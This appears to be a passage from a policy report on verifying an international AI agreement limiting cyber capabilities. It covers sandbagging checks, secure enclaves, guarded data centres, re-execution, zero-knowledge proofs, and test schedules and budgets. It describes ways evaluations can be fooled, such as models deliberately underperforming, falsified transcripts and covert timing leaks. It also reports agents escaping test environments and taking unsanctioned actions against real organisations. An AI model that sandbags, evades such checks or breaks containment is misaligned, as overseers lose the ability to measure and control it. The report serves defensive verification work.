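The Verifier may gain an advantage over time, though. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility that an agreement could subject whatever a party submits to tests not yet invented. Suppose the states kept a sealed copy of every model that passed the cyber test. Retesting one with a new method would cost about $18,000 at current prices, and a Prover that cheated would have to count on no method exposing it for years. This would deter a state that cares about its reputation, but not one that needs only a few months of secret use.

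The value of a pass also depends on whom the states fear. Under the cyber rule, that is ordinary criminals. If only the Prover can unlock an ability, criminals can't use it unless the secret leaks or they recover the ability themselves, most likely by fine-tuning. A test that includes fine-tuning imitates what they would do, so a low score after fine-tuning is fairly good evidence that they couldn't use the ability. The same score would be much weaker evidence under a rule that limits what the Prover's own military can do, because the Prover knows exactly how to recover what it hid.

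Fine-tuning also catches honest mistakes. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer may try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, and then unknowingly report a score that is too low. A Prover in that position has good reason to want the check.

Most of the evidence for fine-tuning comes from models that researchers had deliberately trained to underperform, many of them small. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags without being trained to may be harder to unlock. The checks therefore make deception harder, in some cases considerably, but a low score still doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The two states could write the clearance to say only that, after training on 40 solved tasks of the same kind, the model still solved fewer than 20% of the pool. The Verifier can check that claim, and a developer that later finds a better way to draw out the ability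 would have to report it.

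## Testing a rival's model without exposing secrets

Fine-tuning, the most successful check for sandbagging, requires a copy of the model's weights, and a leak would give the Verifier the Prover's whole model. The cyber test's tasks also have to stay hidden from the Prover. If they leaked, the Verifier would have to spend about $400,000 on new ones.

### One protected test from start to finish

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot whose steps the two states could adapt. Engineers would first write the harness, the scoring code and the rule that limits the output, using a mock model and mock tasks instead of the real ones.

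Both sides then read the program and sign it. The Prover has to trust its reviewers to notice a hidden channel, such as a line that encodes part of the weights in how many seconds it delays the result, and the Verifier has to trust its own reviewers to notice any line that makes the model fail.

The states also have to trust the software that the program runs on. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and that people found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. The states could isolate the test with a hypervisor, software that separates virtual computers on the same machine. Some open-source hypervisors expose only tens of thousands of lines to attack, so a team could realistically audit them.

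Next, the Prover calculates a fingerprint of the weights, and the Verifier does the same for the tasks. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number computed from a file. Changing even one weight or task changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The two sides exchange fingerprints before the test, so neither can swap its file later without the other noticing. The Verifier still needs other evidence that the Prover chose the right file.

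The machine then has to prove what it is running, a step called attestation. The chip uses a private key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a list of its software, from the lowest layer up to the approved program. An attestation service compares the list with what both sides expect. Both sides have to trust the service, and also that the manufacturer kept no copy of the key and that nobody has extracted it from the chip. Anyone who had the key could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave and read both secrets.

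If the attestation succeeds, each side sends its encrypted file and the key to decrypt it through a channel that only the enclave can read. The program checks the fingerprints and runs the test. The Prover can't see the tasks, so it relies on limits in the approved code to protect its model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program could let a task send text to the model but not read individual weights.

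Finally, the program writes "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", adds the fingerprints of the model, tasks and code, and signs the message with the chip's key. The states have already agreed how much the Verifier may learn, and the Prover can check the message's size and content before it leaves. Releasing the message at a fixed time would prevent its timing from revealing information. The enclave then shuts down and erases any remaining data.

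The signature shows that this program ran on these files. It provides no evidence that the tasks were any good.

### What the pilot showed

OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy software, ran the pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of AISI's secret tests. It ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, and NVIDIA and Microsoft provided the attestation services.

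Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the program and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for evaluating AI across two organizations. The test showed that the two could agree on a program and get its result without giving each other their files.

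The pilot provided much less evidence about security. The files were stand-ins, so nobody had much to lose, and the team didn't report any attempt to break in. The researcher could also see the model's architecture (the design of its internal parts), which a company would normally want to hide. A frontier model needs many chips, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the chips could leak information about the model. The test also didn't include agent tasks, which would require target computers inside the protected area.

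Approving a real harness would take far longer than half an hour. Participants in the pilot found the technical detail heavy and suggested something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser, but officials from a rival state would probably want every detail.

OpenMined has also announced what it calls the first "double-blind evaluation" of a proprietary, frontier-class model. If both the model and the questions were secret, as the name suggests, that test went further than the pilot.

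### How far to trust existing chips

Enclaves add little to the cost of running a model. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for H100 chips, although they didn't measure it in the pilot. A 5% slowdown would add about $900 to the $18,000 cyber test. Harack and colleagues report that NVIDIA advertised its next generation, Blackwell, as running large protected clusters at close to normal speed. The slowdown may be different for long agent runs, so the states should time some practice runs with and without the protection.

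Security against a state is a much bigger problem. According to Harack and colleagues, NVIDIA didn't intend the protection on H100-generation chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. An intelligence agency with the machine in its own building would have far more resources than that student. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and related functions.

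Inspecting the chips doesn't solve this. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. If the United States and China used an American chip, China would have to trust that the chip's designer had not built in a back door. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

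Existing enclaves may be good enough for a regulator testing a company in its own country, where the company risks legal penalties if it tampers with the machine. Rival states need stronger protection. Replacing insecure chips on a large scale would be expensive. For example, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A room that both sides guard

A mutually verified data center relies more on physical security than on secrets inside a chip. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the Verifier supplies and operates the computers in an inner room, and can trust them because it chose them. The Prover controls the outer room, where it blocks unapproved wires and radio signals, supervises the operators and searches people as they leave. These controls let the Prover trust that only the agreed message gets out.

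Someone could still bribe a guard or smuggle in a tiny transmitter. Harack and colleagues point out that as electronics shrink, it becomes harder to prove that no device in a building can send a signal. But guarding one room is a more familiar job than finding a hidden flaw among billions of transistors.

The room for the cyber test could be small. A hundred chips could finish the 2,000 runs in under a day and would cost about $3 million at $30,000 each, not counting the building, shielding and guards. The states could reuse the room for many models.

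A Prover whose model runs on its own type of chip would have to convert the code for the Verifier's machines, and both sides would have to check that the converted model performs equally well. Imitating the Prover's chips in software would be far too slow. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation.

Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centers among the projects that states need to start early. They note that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so a guarded room may be ready sooner than a chip that can withstand attacks by a state.

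### Checking a sample of the Prover's own runs

Another option is partial re-execution, in which the Prover runs the whole test in its own data center and a random sample of the runs is then repeated in a small guarded room. The Prover first commits to its weights by giving the Verifier their fingerprint, so it can't train the model on the tasks after seeing them. After the test, it commits to the transcripts in the same way. The Verifier chooses which runs to repeat only after this, so the Prover can't falsify only the runs that won't be repeated.

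Suppose the model solves its task in 440 of the 2,000 runs, or 22%. The Prover would have to turn at least 41 successes into failures to get below 20%. If the Verifier repeats 150 randomly chosen runs, it has a 96% chance of including at least one of those 41. The repeats would cost about $1,350.

The Verifier also has to choose the random numbers that the model uses to pick its tokens. Otherwise, the Prover could privately repeat a run until the model failed and submit that transcript, which would pass the check. The target computers need checking too, because if the Prover sabotaged one so that a successful attack appeared to fail, an unaltered model would still reproduce the recorded commands exactly and the transcript would pass.

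The main drawback of partial re-execution is that the Prover sees all 200 tasks. The method needs little computation, but the Verifier then has to write new tasks for the next model. It therefore makes more sense for public tasks, or for secret ones the Verifier is about to retire.

### Making a run repeatable

Partial re-execution works only if repeating an honest run produces the same output. If one token differs, the model may choose a different command, and the rest of the run may differ greatly from the original. Testers can average out random variation in a score by making more attempts, but that doesn't show whether a particular transcript is genuine.

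Baker and colleagues identify six sources of variation in a model's answers and suggest a remedy for each.

| Source of variation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The program deliberately picks tokens at random | Record the "seed" that generates the random numbers and use it again |
| The model handles several requests together, and they affect one another | Repeat the whole batch of requests |
| Rounding errors depend on the order of additions | Use whole-number arithmetic, or hardware that always adds in the same order |
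| Numbers exceed the largest value the chip can store | Use an overflow method that doesn't depend on the order of operations |
| The two sides' software rounds differently | Agree on the rounding procedure |
| The hardware makes a rare error | Repeat calculations that give a very different result |

A computer that keeps only three significant digits illustrates the rounding problem. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, which may finish in a different order each time. The total can therefore vary slightly, and even a tiny difference can change which token the model picks.

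Baker and colleagues think all six problems can be solved without much new research. But the remedies may reduce speed, because chips often run faster when the order of additions can vary. Converting a model to whole numbers also changes its weights slightly, so the Prover would have to release the converted version. Otherwise, the Verifier would have tested a slightly different model from the one released.

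Agent tasks add variation that the six remedies don't cover, because a target computer's clock or a network delay can change what the model reads. The program can check the model by feeding it the recorded replies from the target computer and seeing whether it issues the same commands. Separately, the program can check that the replies were genuine by running the commands on a fresh copy of the target.

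### Proofs that don't rely on the hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing a secret it used. For an AI model, the Prover would commit to the weights, run the model and produce a proof that its answers came from those weights. The Verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the Prover's chips.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that such proofs took about 500,000 times as much as ordinary use of a model. They started from a 2024 result in which proving one inference, which they treated as roughly one token, took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100 chip. In an ordinary benchmark, the same model on the same type of chip produced 668 tokens a second, or about 536,000 tokens in 803 seconds.

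Proving every step of the cyber test would cost about $9 billion, assuming the proof makes the test 500,000 times as expensive. It would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 80% of the compute in a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run. Baker and colleagues noted that the technology was improving rapidly, so the estimate is now best treated as outdated. Even if the overhead fell a thousandfold, though, the test would cost about $9 million.

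The Prover could instead prove a small random sample of tokens. At the 2024 speed, one chip could prove 100 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model in about 22 hours. Such a sample would probably expose a Prover that had used a different model throughout, but it would probably miss one that had changed a single crucial token in each of a few dozen runs.

Zero-knowledge proofs also leave some secrets exposed. The methods that Baker and colleagues reviewed didn't hide the model's architecture. And because the Prover runs the model itself, it sees the test tasks, as it does with partial re-execution.

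The table compares the four settings for the 2,000-run cyber test.

| Setting | Security | Readiness | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave on existing chips | Hides both secrets, but a state may be able to break it | Available now, with one small published pilot | About $900 at a 5% slowdown |
| Mutually verified data center | Hides both secrets if the physical security holds | Probably a few years of work | About $3 million for chips, plus the site and guards |
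| Partial re-execution | Catches widespread falsification but reveals the tasks | Needs repeatable runs and a small guarded room | About $1,350 for reruns and $400,000 for new tasks, plus the room |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hides the weights but reveals the tasks and possibly the architecture | Too slow for a full test in 2025 | About $9 billion at the 2025 estimate |

The guarded room looks like the best choice for rival states. It protects both secrets, and the states can spread its cost over many tests. They could also use enclaves inside the room, so that a spy would have to defeat both the guards and the chip's security.

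### Tying the tested model to the released one

Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the enclave runs the same weights and code during the test as during deployment, to make sure the Prover releases the model it submitted. The signed test result already contains the fingerprint of the weights. After release, the Prover's chips would calculate the fingerprint of the model they load and sign that too. Harack and colleagues suggest that the rules could even ban monitored chips from running any model with an unknown fingerprint.

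These signatures come from many chips in the Prover's own buildings, so they have all the weaknesses of existing enclaves. The Verifier could use re-execution as a second check, picking random entries from the committed record of real use, which can also help expose sandbagging, and repeating them with the tested weights in the guarded room. If another model had produced one answer in 100, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those answers about 95% of the time. The answers have to be exactly repeatable, or differences caused by a slightly altered model could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

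Storing the records would add only around 0.01% to the cost of running the model, according to Baker and colleagues. Privacy is a greater obstacle, because some customers pay for a service that keeps no data. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could select a few records by their fingerprints, without reading the records themselves, and the Prover would then store only those.

The fingerprint will also stop matching if the Prover fixes a minor fault or compresses the model to run faster, even though the model's hacking ability may not have changed. The states would need a rule for such updates, perhaps a short test for small changes and the full test for new training. They would also have to fingerprint the surrounding code, or harness, since a better one can let the same weights do more.

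The cyber test adds a complication because the Verifier tests a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, while the Prover releases one that does. Baker and colleagues propose certificates in which a chip signs a statement that specific code and data produced a model. The Prover could use such a certificate to show that it made the released version by adding safety training to the tested version. Developers have built and published a limited form of this technology.

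Neither fingerprints nor certificates provide evidence about computers that the Verifier doesn't know about. Anyone who copies the weights to an unmonitored machine can change and run the model there without leaving a record.

### Open code and secret tasks

Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some details of a verification method secret and disclosing others so that experts can find its flaws. The cyber test does this with open code and secret tasks, but the Prover then cannot tell whether the tasks are fair. The Verifier might include tasks that are far too easy, or hide answers in the instructions, so that a compliant model goes over the limit. Harack and colleagues ask "who watches the watchers" in evaluations that preserve privacy, and that question clearly applies to secret tasks.

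The two sides could open a random sample of tasks after the test. The Verifier has already committed to all the tasks by giving the Prover their fingerprint, so it can't swap out a bad one. If 20 of the 200 were unfair, opening 20 at random would expose at least one about 89% of the time. The Verifier would then have to replace the 20 opened tasks, which would cost about $40,000. A neutral expert could examine the rest in the guarded room.

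The program could also choose some details of a target network at random during the test, such as its passwords, computer names and security flaws. Both sides would read the code that builds the network, so the Prover would know which kinds of flaw might appear but not which ones its model would face. A list of memorized answers would be useless, though the model could still sandbag on all tasks of this type.

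### Keeping the model inside

A protected test also has to keep the model inside the test environment. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* reports that models from both companies took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during AISI's cyber tests. In October 2026, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the remaining work.

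A sealed room with no internet connection reduces this danger, but the secrecy makes the model harder to supervise. When an agent left its assigned task in an earlier AISI test, staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, but nobody outside can watch a run in an enclave that releases only a verdict. The approved program therefore needs automatic limits on what the model can reach, and the states have to pay engineers to try to break those limits before the test.

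Each side should also be able to cut the power in an emergency. The Prover could misuse this to stop a test that its model was about to fail, so an interrupted test should count as inconclusive, and the model should not be released until it has completed a new test.

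## Setting a schedule and a budget for the whole regime

If a protected test stops early or ends without a clear result, the Prover has to wait, and the wait may cost it far more than the test does. The states therefore need to agree in advance when each test takes place, how long it may last and what happens if the result is unclear.

### What should trigger a test

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to agree on. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) draws its conclusions about each state's nuclear program roughly once a year. A developer that released a dangerous model the day after a yearly test would have almost a year before the next one. The IAEA partly fills such gaps with extra reports that states can choose to send every quarter or month, and with a database of public sources that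 updates twice a day.

The states could also test a model whenever its training compute passes a threshold. California's law on frontier models, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under a stricter schedule, the states could test at 10^25 FLOP, at every doubling after that, and again at the end of training. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need seven tests. A compute threshold misses abilities that come from better algorithms, distillation or a new harness. Baker and colleagues expect violations to need less and less compute as chips and algorithms improve, so the states would have to keep revising the threshold. They also note that small differences in compute tend to make small differences in performance, so a developer that stops just short of the threshold loses little performance.

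A jump in benchmark scores can reveal some of what a compute trigger misses. If a new model does much better than earlier ones on public programming tests, it is probably better at hacking too. But scores can't jump on a benchmark where most models are already close to the maximum, and a model trained narrowly on hacking may not stand out on general tests. A dishonest Prover could also lower the scores on purpose.

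The cyber rule restricts release, so the natural time to test is before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is too late for some of the worst risks, which may arise while a company is using the model internally. During a test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

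European law has a similar gap. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the AI Act while a company is still testing a model, unless the model gets out and affects the EU market.

After release, the Prover may retrain the model or give it new tools. Fingerprints would reveal these changes, but not a better harness that someone else has built for the same model. No single trigger for testing covers every case, so the states would do best to screen the model at intervals during training, test it before release, and repeat the screen after any significant change.

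### How often is often enough

Baker and colleagues give the rule of thumb that, for most verification methods, detecting a violation *X* times sooner costs about *X* times as much. The table applies this rule to the full cyber test, which costs about $106,000 per model in the plan described below.

| Time between tests | Average wait for the next test | Cost per model per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 183 days | $106,000 |
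| Three months | 46 days | $425,000 |
| One month | 15 days | $1.3 million |
| One week | 3.5 days | $5.5 million |

Moving from yearly to quarterly tests cuts the average delay in detecting a violation by more than four months, for about $320,000. Moving from monthly to weekly tests cuts it by 12 days, for over $4 million, and makes little sense when the test itself takes four weeks. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that detecting a violation a few hours sooner is of limited value if the parties need days to ask for explanations and decide what to do.

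The rule of thumb leaves out the cost of writing the tasks. The states can reuse tasks across tests, so doubling the number of tests less than doubles the total cost.

### How long evaluators have had

In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with one to three weeks have to rely on standard prompts and public benchmarks, and can usually uncover only obvious problems.

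Under the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least that long for access levels AL1 and AL2, and longer for AL3, which includes access to the model's inner workings. As of January 2026, they had found no company that gave outsiders more than 20 business days.

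A longer test requires the developer to assign staff to oversee it and may force it to delay the release. The model may also change so much during a four-week test that the evaluators end up testing a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer in a hurry can partly make up for a short test by giving evaluators deeper access, for instance to token probabilities.

Some evaluators got much more time in late 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 4,000 working hours in total. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project. These teams are studying how OpenAI trains and monitors its models and how good its own tests are, so their timetables are only a loose guide to how long a test of one ability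 should take.

### What current arrangements require

Few governments can force a developer to have its model tested. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models in any jurisdiction they studied outside the EU. Almost all the evaluation bodies they found lack the power to act on their results. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. In the United States, Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028, which, like any yearly check, will leave the months between audits unchecked.

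The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this power includes fining the models' developers. Article 92 of the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

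So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that it could open investigations (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In late November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

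The most extensive access now is voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have offices, company computers and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

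OpenAI announced its own program in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September. Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics say the program falls well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

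In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study but agrees that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. Under those terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

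Evaluators inside a company can look for the problems that pre-release tests miss. The European Commission AI Office's *Call for participants* asks experts for advice on this approach. But the companies choose the evaluators and can limit what the evaluators see. A Verifier could hardly accept those terms from a rival state, and few states would let a rival's staff work inside their leading AI company for months. The two states in the cyber example would therefore have to rely mainly on code-based evaluation.

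### A tiered plan for the cyber rule

Suppose the two states together produce 20 new models and major updates a year. Giving each one the most thorough test would be slow and expensive, so every model first gets a short screening test. Models that may be near the limit get the full test, and an unclear result leads to an intensive inquiry.

The screen uses 60 random tasks from the 200, with one attempt at each. The states use a limit of 12% instead of 20% to allow for better harnesses. A model clears the screen if it solves at most two tasks. A model with a true score of 12% would clear it about 2% of the time.

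A sandbagging model could pass the screen by deliberately failing tasks, so the program also trains a copy of the model on the 40 solved practice tasks and runs the screen again. Because this training can improve even a model that isn't sandbagging, the copy passes if it solves no more than six tasks. A copy with a true score of 20% would pass about 3% of the time. The training and the second set of runs add less than $700, but the Prover has to allow fine-tuning on every model.

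Any model trained with much more compute than those already tested, or with a jump in its benchmark scores, should take the full test even if it clears the screen. The states should also pick two others at random each year for the full test, which over time would give them an idea of how often the screen is wrong.

The full test consists of 320 practice runs to choose a harness, 2,000 scored runs on the model and 2,000 on its trained copy. The model passes if it scores below 11% and the copy scores below 19%. These marks are one point under the limits of 12% and 20%, which keeps the chance of passing by luck at about 1% for a model as erratic as the invented one. A model that scores 21% or more fails. Any other result leads to an inquiry.

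In the inquiry, the program raises the token limit from two million to 32 million and makes five attempts at each task with the model and five with its trained copy. Six people have 30 business days to read transcripts, improve the harness and repair faults. Because the inquiry has tried a much larger budget, the states can reduce the safety margin and set the limit at 18%. A pass mark of 16.5% then keeps the chance of a lucky pass at about 1%. The trained copy must still stay clearly below 20%.

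| | Screen | Full test | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 120 | 4,320 | 2,000 |
| Token limit per run | 2 million | 2 million | 32 million |
| Compute | 7 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Cost of the runs | $1,100 | $39,000 | $287,000 |
| Staff | 2 people | 4 people | 6 people |
| Business days | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Total cost | $4,400 | $106,000 | $434,000 |
| Chance that a model at the working limit passes by luck | 2% | 1% | 1% |

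The totals include staff time at $100 an hour and the cost of an AI inspector that reads the transcripts of the full test and the inquiry. They exclude the cost of the tasks, which the states write once a year and use for every model.

We assume that ten of the 20 models take the full test: four because of a jump in compute or benchmark scores, four because they solve too many tasks in the screen, and two chosen at random. We also assume that two of the ten then need an inquiry.

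| | Number per year | Runs | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 20 | 2,400 | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | $88,000 |
| Full tests | 10 | 43,200 | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP | $1,060,000 |
| Inquiries | 2 | 4,000 | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | $868,000 |
| Tasks, human times and solved examples | | | | $780,000 |
| Total | | 49,600 | 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP | $2.8 million |

That is about $140,000 per model. The compute is roughly 1/11,000 of a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would occupy the 100 chips in the guarded room for about 52 days a year. The work would take nine full-time staff, four of them working on the tasks. The chips would add $1 million a year if they lasted three years, and the building and guards would cost extra.

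The runs, which account for about $1 million of the total, are the part of the budget most likely to grow. If the cost of running the best models keeps rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated for 2024 and 2025, the runs in the same schedule could cost $3 million to $18 million a year later.

False passes are more likely to come from cheating than from luck. Nobody has measured how often training on solved tasks would expose a model that a state had carefully prepared. If it exposed seven in ten such models, the other three would pass no matter how many runs the Verifier paid for, unless a later retest of the sealed copies caught them.

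All three stages together take 52 business days, or more than ten weeks, per model. The states can warn the Prover earlier by screening the model during training. The seven screens for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $31,000. If the Prover learned halfway through training that its model was near the limit, it could book the full test early or change its release plans.

### When the result is unclear

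The invented model would trigger an inquiry. It would almost certainly fail the screen, because it would solve about 12 of the 60 tasks. In the full test it scores 19.5%, well above the pass mark of 11% but below the rule's 20% limit.

Baker and colleagues list several responses to an unclear finding, from a simple question to a partial penalty. Asking the Prover for an explanation costs almost nothing and may be enough if, say, a new harness caused a burst of errors. Past arms control treaties had permanent expert commissions to handle such questions, and the two states could set one up before the first test.

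The Verifier could also pay for more runs. To tell a true score of 19.5% from one of 20%, with a 5% chance of error either way, the program would need about 87 attempts at each task, or 17,400 runs in total, which would cost about $156,000. The Verifier would probably learn from the extra runs that the model complies at two million tokens, but not what it can do with a larger token budget.

When tested more deeply, at 32 million tokens per run, the invented model instead scores 24% and fails the inquiry. The agreement therefore has to specify that the inquiry's score counts. Otherwise, the Prover could object that its model met the rule as written and that the Verifier changed the conditions afterwards.

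If a case is still unclear, the Verifier may ask for access that the Prover would normally refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the test release more information, but warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data. People could also inspect the Prover's records directly, starting with the Prover's own employees, who may already have access. The Verifier's staff would see the code only if that failed.

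In an extreme case, the Verifier could demand that the Prover shut down some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation. The cyber rule seldom requires this, because the Prover can delay releasing a model that is still awaiting release. Even a delay may be expensive. If each day cost the Prover $10 million in lost sales, a six-week inquiry would cost it $420 million, almost a thousand times the price of the inquiry itself.

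The Prover bears that cost because the states presume that a model is over the limit. To keep a hostile Verifier from dragging out the process, the states could allow only one inquiry and one rerun per model. A neutral panel would then have ten business days to decide. If the Verifier's own tasks or equipment cause a delay, the states could count it against the Verifier, for example by shortening its remaining time.

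A Prover might also try to get away with many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. To discourage this, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. The states would have to use this carefully, because an honest Prover with a 10% chance of an unclear result in each full test would still get three or more in ten tests about 7% of the time. A run of unclear results would justify more frequent full tests for that Prover well before it justified a penalty.
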